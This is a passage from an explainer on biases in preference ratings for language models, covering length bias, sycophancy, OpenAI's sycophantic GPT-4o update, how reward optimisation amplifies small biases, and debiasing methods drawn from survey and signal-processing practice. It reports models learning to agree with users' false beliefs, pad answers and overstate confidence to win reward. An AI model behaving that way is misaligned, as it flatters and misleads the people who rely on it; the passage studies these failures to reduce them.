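The best recent evidence on length comes from *JudgmentBench* (2026). Yang, Chen and colleagues had a language model write legal documents for 30 tasks, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. In paired comparisons, practising lawyers preferred the document with the higher target quality 66.9% of the time, but that document was also longer in 99.3% of cases.

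To test the effect of length, the researchers regenerated the weaker documents, which had been shorter than the excellent ones, to make them longer by about the same number of words. Twelve of the lawyers then made 300 comparisons that matched their earlier ones. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1).

If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, we can split these figures into an effect of length and an effect of everything else. In Bradley-Terry units, the effect of length is about 0.56 and the effect of the remaining difference in quality is about 0.30. Length has the larger effect, so the order reverses, as it did with responses A and B.

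The split doesn't prove that the lawyers were wrong to prefer longer documents. A longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and the regenerated documents may have contained useful additions. Yang and colleagues make the same point, though they also suggest that the lawyers may have used length as a shortcut. The median comparison took less than two minutes. In the original data, the size of the length gap hardly mattered. The better document won 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

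Other work gives weaker or opposite results. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest tendency for people to choose longer responses. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often value the extra detail in longer responses and sometimes ask for it.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried to isolate the features. They had a language model rewrite responses to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The features' average correlation with human preference was −0.12, so people slightly disliked them on average. People may therefore reward length when it seems to bring more content, and give little or no credit for obvious padding.

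### Agreement and confident tone

People tend to rate an AI system higher when it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones. In both, participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher on average, and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four AI personas in discussions about participants' opinions. The objective persona scored 3.66 for respect, and the most sycophantic one 4.47.

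The preference has limits. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged responses to work and personal conflicts. They rated neutral or affirmative responses higher than critical ones, but their ratings fell when the responses became openly sycophantic. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more flattering of two responses only about half the time. Mild agreement seems to raise ratings in a way that blatant flattery does not, so a developer who tests only for blatant flattery could miss the bias.

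Confidence has a less uniform effect. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for features that predict which response people choose. They trained a small neural network to describe each pair of responses by a few differences, had a language model name those differences, and estimated how each one changed a response's win rate against another of equal length.

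| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |

The direction of the preference depends on the setting. PRISM's organisers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where raters preferred balance to firm opinions. These findings are correlations, and an evasive answer in HH-RLHF may really have been less helpful. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could still learn to penalise all uncertainty, even when the facts justify it. A reasonable preference in the training data would then become a bias on new prompts.

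Groups lean in different directions, so combining datasets might cancel some biases, but only if the opposing groups happen to balance. Tastes also differ within datasets. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in one of the seven datasets prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, although lists have a large advantage overall.

### What thumbs-up data contributed to the GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update combined several changes, including a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to the model's memory of users, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward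 sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen without any signal becoming less accurate. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response 1 point below an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 points above. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the flattering response is 0.5 points behind overall. At 50%, it is 0.25 points ahead. With more thumbs data, the developer could estimate the 1.5 more precisely, but would still have to decide how much weight to give the thumbs signal.

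OpenAI has not published the weights or a test that removes only the thumbs signal, so the signal's contribution remains uncertain. The company also says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the update on too much attention to short-term feedback.

Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this bias because users rate answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. Someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater is less likely to hold that belief.

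The bias also affected the decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results for this update were good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and released the update. A larger trial would probably only have made the favourable result more certain.

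### How optimisation magnifies a small error

A rater who slightly favours agreement still chooses many responses that disagree. A language model trained on the resulting reward can learn to agree nearly every time. Developers usually reward high scores while penalising departures from the original model. Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal result of such training,

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

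Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training weights it. If agreeing responses receive a bonus of $\delta$ and otherwise have the same range of rewards as corrective ones, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta\delta}$.

Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and a response that agrees gets a bonus of 0.25. If two responses are otherwise equal, the one that agrees wins only 56% of comparisons.

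| Strength of optimisation, $\beta$ | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 97% |

Random errors in the reward don't have this effect. If they are equally common and equally large among agreeing and corrective responses, they multiply both sides of the odds by the same factor, so the share that agrees stays the same.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions to which they added a user's wrong answer or doubt. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then generated several new responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates amplified the reward's existing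 tendency. The chosen response agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher on average, and less often on the others.

Bias can also grow earlier, when the reward model learns from the ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train four reward models. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, people had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the trained models favoured jargon much more often than people did, and contradicted the human majority in over half of cases. The five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. However, the reward models favoured flattery about as often as people did.

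Suppressing one error in training can push a model toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with and without a penalty for length. The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

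### When random error is the larger problem

Bias sets the limit on accuracy, but a project with few labels may be nowhere near that limit. In the formula for the mean squared error, $b^2 + v/n$, the two terms are equal when

$$n = \frac{v}{b^2}$$

With a bias of 0.25 and a variance of 1, random error is larger than the bias when there are fewer than 16 ratings. HelpSteer2's noise ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 of a step, so random error would equal the same bias at between 5 and 14 ratings. Its developers kept about three ratings per response, so noise probably added more error to any single response's score than a bias of that size would have.

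Bias matters more relative to noise when a reward model learns from the whole dataset. Rating noise is independent from one response to the next, so it largely cancels when the model estimates the effect of a feature that many responses share. A bias toward longer responses doesn't cancel, so the model can learn it precisely even when individual labels are very noisy. If raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 56% of the time, the bias equals about one standard error after 64 such comparisons and about four standard errors after 1,000.

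Random error is also dangerous when a developer uses a poorly trained reward model to choose among many responses. Suppose 64 responses are equally good, and the model's scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response will appear about 2.3 points better than average by luck alone. According to Raheja and Pochhi, when such optimisation is pushed too far, the reward model's score usually keeps rising while true quality peaks and then declines. Collecting enough extra labels to cut the random error to a tenth would reduce the illusory gain to about 0.23, but it would not change a consistent bonus that the model gives to longer responses.

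A developer with a small budget may therefore do better to accept some bias in return for more ratings. Suppose the developer can afford either three ratings from unbiased experts or 100 from a crowd with a bias of 0.25, and each rating has a variance of 1. The experts' average has a mean squared error of 0.33, and the crowd's has one of 0.07. The experts would do better only if the developer could afford at least 14 of their ratings.

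## What reduces bias in ratings

Averaging doesn't remove a converter's INL either, so engineers measure it. They feed in known voltages, record the error in each output, and use those errors to correct later readings. Doing the same for ratings requires responses of known quality, which are hard to find. Developers can also estimate a bias from the ratings themselves, arrange the comparisons so that it cancels, or change what raters see and know.

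### Calibration and dither in converters

The bowed converter that outputs 125 for an input of 128 needs both calibration and dither. With dither alone, an input of 128.3 produces an average output of about 125.3, which is precise but wrong. With calibration alone, the engineer knows that an output of 125 means an input of 128, but each reading is still a whole number of steps. With both, the engineer can convert the average of 125.3 to 128.3.

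In the 2005 simulation by Attivissimo and colleagues, calibration alone raised an eight-bit converter's effective resolution only from 7.66 to 7.90 bits. Calibration combined with dither and averaging produced the 13.9 bits reported earlier.

Attivissimo, Giaquinto and Savino, in *Chebyshev Polynomials and Dither Techniques for Static Characteristic Linearization in A/D Converters*, use a sine wave as the known input. A perfectly linear converter would reproduce the wave, but one with a curved response adds tones at multiples of the wave's frequency. A computer can calculate the shape of the curve from the strengths of these tones and invert it. The test needs only about 8,000 readings, whatever the converter's resolution. Dither makes the test more accurate by smoothing the converter's staircase response into a curve that a formula can describe. The table gives the effective resolution of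 two simulated converters, in bits.

| Converter | Neither method | Dither | Dither and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular INL | 6.13 | 6.28 | 9.16 |
| Smooth INL | 6.20 | 6.26 | 9.63 |

Adding calibration to dither reduced the typical error to about a seventh in the first converter and a tenth in the second.

### Items with known answers

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, apply a similar idea to surveys. They ask calibration questions that have the same objective answer for everyone, so differences in the answers reveal differences in how people use the scale. Among about 3,350 online workers, they found substantial differences that correlated with demographics.

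Suppose a rater scores two items on a scale from 0 to 10, giving a 4 to an item whose true value is 2 and a 7 to one whose true value is 8. If the rater's scores follow a straight line, each extra point of true value adds half a point to the score, and an item with a true value of 0 would get a 3. A score of 5 would then mean a true value of 4. Two items can't show whether the relationship is curved, for example because the rater is especially generous to mediocre responses. If the rater rounds to whole numbers, each score can also be off by up to half a point, so a developer would need several items with known values, or some noise, to measure the line accurately.

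The known items must also vary in whatever causes the bias. If they are all equally long, a developer cannot use them to measure a preference for length. To measure a preference for agreement with the user, a developer could use factual questions in which the user states a wrong answer, then count how often raters choose the response that repeats it. The result might not apply to relationship advice, where there are no known correct answers.

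Some procedures that developers call calibration don't compare ratings with known values. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters separately scored the same five sessions with a voice assistant, then met to discuss their disagreements before scoring the main set. Such a meeting brings raters' scores closer together, but if all three were half a point too generous beforehand, they would probably still be too generous afterwards.

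Ghafouri and colleagues suggest including items that any attentive rater should agree on, such as responses that are obviously wrong or off-topic. Repeated ratings of these items show how much inconsistency to expect from an attentive rater. The items also help a developer find careless raters, but an off-topic response is so poor that a slight preference for length would hardly affect its rating.

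Finding a trusted reference is hard, because the reference for helpfulness is usually someone else's judgement, which may have the same bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Nectar, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 ranked. GPT-4 rewards detail, so calibrating raters against its rankings would teach them to reward detail too.

### Anchoring vignettes

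Survey researchers can compare how people use a scale without knowing any true values. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2008) ask people to rate themselves and the hypothetical people described in short anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so differences in the vignette ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale.

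For AI responses, the vignette could be a fixed reference response that every rater scores. Suppose two raters both give a new response a 4, but the first gives the reference a 4 and the second gives it a 2. The first considers the new response about as good as the reference, and the second considers it better. King and colleagues' simplest correction replaces each rating with its position relative to the vignettes.

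Comparing each response with a reference response corrects for differences between raters, but not for errors they share. If every rater scores long responses 0.25 too high and the reference is short, a long response's score relative to the reference will still be 0.25 too high.

The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for what they are really rating. That should be easier to satisfy here than in a health survey, because the reference and the new item are both AI responses. The method also assumes that everyone sees the vignette as representing the same level. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tests both assumptions on widely used health vignettes, using data that include responses from 52,388 people in ten countries. The results were encouraging for the first assumption, but people in different countries and socioeconomic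 groups understood the vignettes to describe substantially different levels of health. A reference response full of technical terms could cause the same problem if experts found it excellent and beginners found it poor.

Statisticians can also estimate how each person uses the scale from that person's ordinary ratings. *Case Study 3*, a chapter in the textbook *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, describes a model that does this for a customer satisfaction survey. The adjusted ratings were more closely related to what customers bought. With AI responses, a developer would need to assign items to raters at random, because someone who received poor responses would otherwise look like a harsh rater.

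### Estimating the effect of length and removing it

A developer who suspects a particular bias can add it to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the lengths of the two responses, and $\gamma$ is the advantage per unit of length. After fitting the model, the developer ignores the length term and ranks by the rewards. Arena's leaderboard has shown rankings adjusted for length and formatting by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

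Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, adjusted for length, formatting and language using 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's equivalent of Arena. An answer's odds of winning were 8% higher when it was one standard deviation longer relative to its rival, and 11% higher for the same relative increase in bold text. The adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

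The adjusted ranking did not appear to measure ability better than the original. Its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad benchmark-based measure, was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the original. Adjusting only for formatting gave 0.70, a difference from the original that was within the margin of error. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that better models may also organise their answers more clearly, so an adjustment for presentation could remove real quality along with bias.

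Xu and colleagues prove that when every response has its own reward, comparisons alone cannot separate that reward from the effect of length. Suppose a long response is worth 1.00 and judges add 0.25 for its length. It would win exactly as often if it were worth 1.25 and judges ignored length. In the formula, adding $\delta x$ to every reward and subtracting $\delta$ from $\gamma$ leaves every probability unchanged. In 48 sets of comparisons by AI judges, every value of the length effect fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

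Zilinskas and colleagues could estimate a length effect because they gave each model a single reward for all its answers, while length varied between answers. But interpreting that effect as bias requires assuming that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

A common way to choose between the equally good fits is to assume that quality and length are unrelated, so any tendency for longer responses to win is treated as bias. Whether this helps depends on the data. On one set of LLMBar pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive, a correction for length and formatting, fitted with the help of human verdicts, raised an AI judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the method found 52% of the best summaries before a correction made without human verdicts and 43% after it.

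Xu and colleagues propose two ways to avoid relying on this assumption. The first is to write each answer in two versions, one lengthened with phrases that contain no information. Because the versions share the same content, a judge's preference between them measures the effect of length. This works only if the extra phrases really add nothing. The second is to collect some trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But even with 40, it applied a helpful one only 59% of the time. Buying those 40 from a stronger AI judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the original evaluation by a cheap judge.

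Corrections to reward models can be too weak or too strong. The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.53 to 0.47, the lowest of the methods tested. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the uncorrected reward favoured short responses, and training with it shortened a model's responses by 35%. With successively stronger corrections, response length changed by −4%, +13% and +34%.

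Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used math problems to separate length from correctness. They compared a wrong answer with a short version and a much longer version of the same correct answer. An older reward model favoured the long version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues then found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished long correct answers from short ones and removed it before the model calculated its reward. This reduced the bias in both directions without making the models less accurate.

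### Biases that cancel when the order changes

Randomising the order in which raters see two responses can remove bias toward the one shown first. Suppose response A is better than B by 0.2, but raters add 0.3 to whichever response comes first. They perceive A as 0.5 better when A is first and B as 0.1 better when B is first, which averages to A's true lead of 0.2. Random ordering approaches this average in the long run, but with 100 random orders, the uneven split still leaves a standard error of 0.03. Showing every pair equally often in both orders removes that error.

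If $z$ is whatever the developer randomises and $b(z)$ is the error it causes, the bias cancels when

$$E_z[b(z)] = 0$$

Showing the responses in both orders cancels position bias, because the error in A's lead is 0.3 half the time and −0.3 the other half. It does not cancel length bias, because if A is longer, it gets the same bonus in both orders. Xu and colleagues tested this with five AI judges that favoured elaborate answers. Combining verdicts from both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same as without swapping, while removing the effect of length found 85%. Drawing raters at random cancels their individual biases, but not the average rater's bias.

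Engineers use the same principle in chopping, a method that removes an amplifier's constant error. Suppose an amplifier adds 0.3 millivolts to a 1.0-millivolt signal, giving 1.3. Switches then reverse the signal's sign, so the amplifier outputs −1.0 + 0.3 = −0.7, and reversing that output gives 0.7. The average of 1.3 and 0.7 is 1.0, the original signal.

Dynamic element matching rotates through components that should be identical, so that the differences between them average out. Suppose a circuit has four elements with values of 1.03, 1.01, 0.97 and 0.99, and must combine two of them to produce a value of 2. Always using the first two gives 2.04, whereas rotating through all four gives an average of 2.00. But if all four elements are 1.02, every pair gives 2.04, and rotation doesn't reduce the error. For the same reason, rotating raters doesn't remove a bias towards longer responses if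 all the raters share it.

Swapping the order corrects position bias less well for choices than for perceived leads, because the logistic function is curved. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging both orders removes the preference for one position but makes a judge seem less sensitive to quality. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time. If A is better by 0.5 in Bradley-Terry units, it would win 62% of comparisons without position bias. With this judge, it wins 94% when it comes first and 15% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which implies a lead of only 0.18. If the position effect were 0.3 in the same units, the estimated lead would be only about 2% too small.

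Liu and colleagues measured this in 18 AI judges. Before averaging, one judge chose the first response more than 99% of the time, so its averaged verdicts were nearly all ties. Llama-4-Scout's averaged verdicts responded to quality only 54% as strongly as they did after a correction for position. The median was 93% among the 15 judges that could be compared this way. The correction keeps a record of which response came first and adds a position term to the Bradley-Terry model. This record serves the same purpose as the record of added noise in subtractive dither.

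Order also matters when an AI judge scores a response by choosing from a list of scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. On one dataset, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%, when both would have been 20% without position bias. Averaging over different orders cancelled this preference, but improved agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human scores rose by about 0.08 compared with averaging the same number of ratings in a fixed order. For GPT-OSS-120B, which had little position bias, the gain was about 0.02.

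*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses AI judges' own comparisons to estimate how the order of the options affects their choices. It then uses a smaller set of human comparisons to bring the results closer to what people prefer, because the judges' preferences can still differ from people's after the order effect is removed.

### Changing what raters see and know

A developer can sometimes remove a source of bias before anyone judges the responses. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four language models to summarise news articles. When length was unrestricted, AI judges chose the longer summary in 74% of the pairs with a winner. The researchers then required each summary to be about a tenth as long as its article, and used a program to count the words and send back summaries that missed the target.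 The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Fixing the length avoids having to separate length from quality afterwards, but the ratings then measure how well models write to a set length rather than how well they choose one.

The order of the summaries mattered more once their lengths were similar. When judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and asking judges to reflect on each criterion reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Zarei and colleagues measured consistency, not agreement with people, so a judge could improve on this test and still favour the wrong summary.

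Better-informed judges may also depend less on presentation. The main experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* used sets of 30 answers built from true and false statements. Five answers in each set were entirely true, and some answers had impressive but empty phrases added. Without correction, GPT-4o-mini's comparisons identified 56% of the five best answers on average, while GPT-5.1's identified all of them. The strongest judges cost 10 to 100 times as much per comparison.

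Expert human raters are expensive too. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), 46 people with degrees in the relevant subjects earned $35 an hour, and three of them judged each comparison. If each judgement took ten minutes, a comparison would cost $17.50 in wages. Length can also influence experts. The practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench* changed their preferences when the researchers lengthened the weaker documents.

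Checking the facts before rating could be cheaper, because all the raters can use the same check. Suppose a response repeats a user's false belief, and the 80% of raters who don't know it is false each add 0.25 to its score, for an average bias of 0.20. Telling every rater that the belief is false could remove this bias. At the same wage, a ten-minute check would cost about $6, however many people rated the response. The check would not affect a preference for length or flattery, and if the checker made a mistake, every rater would be given it.
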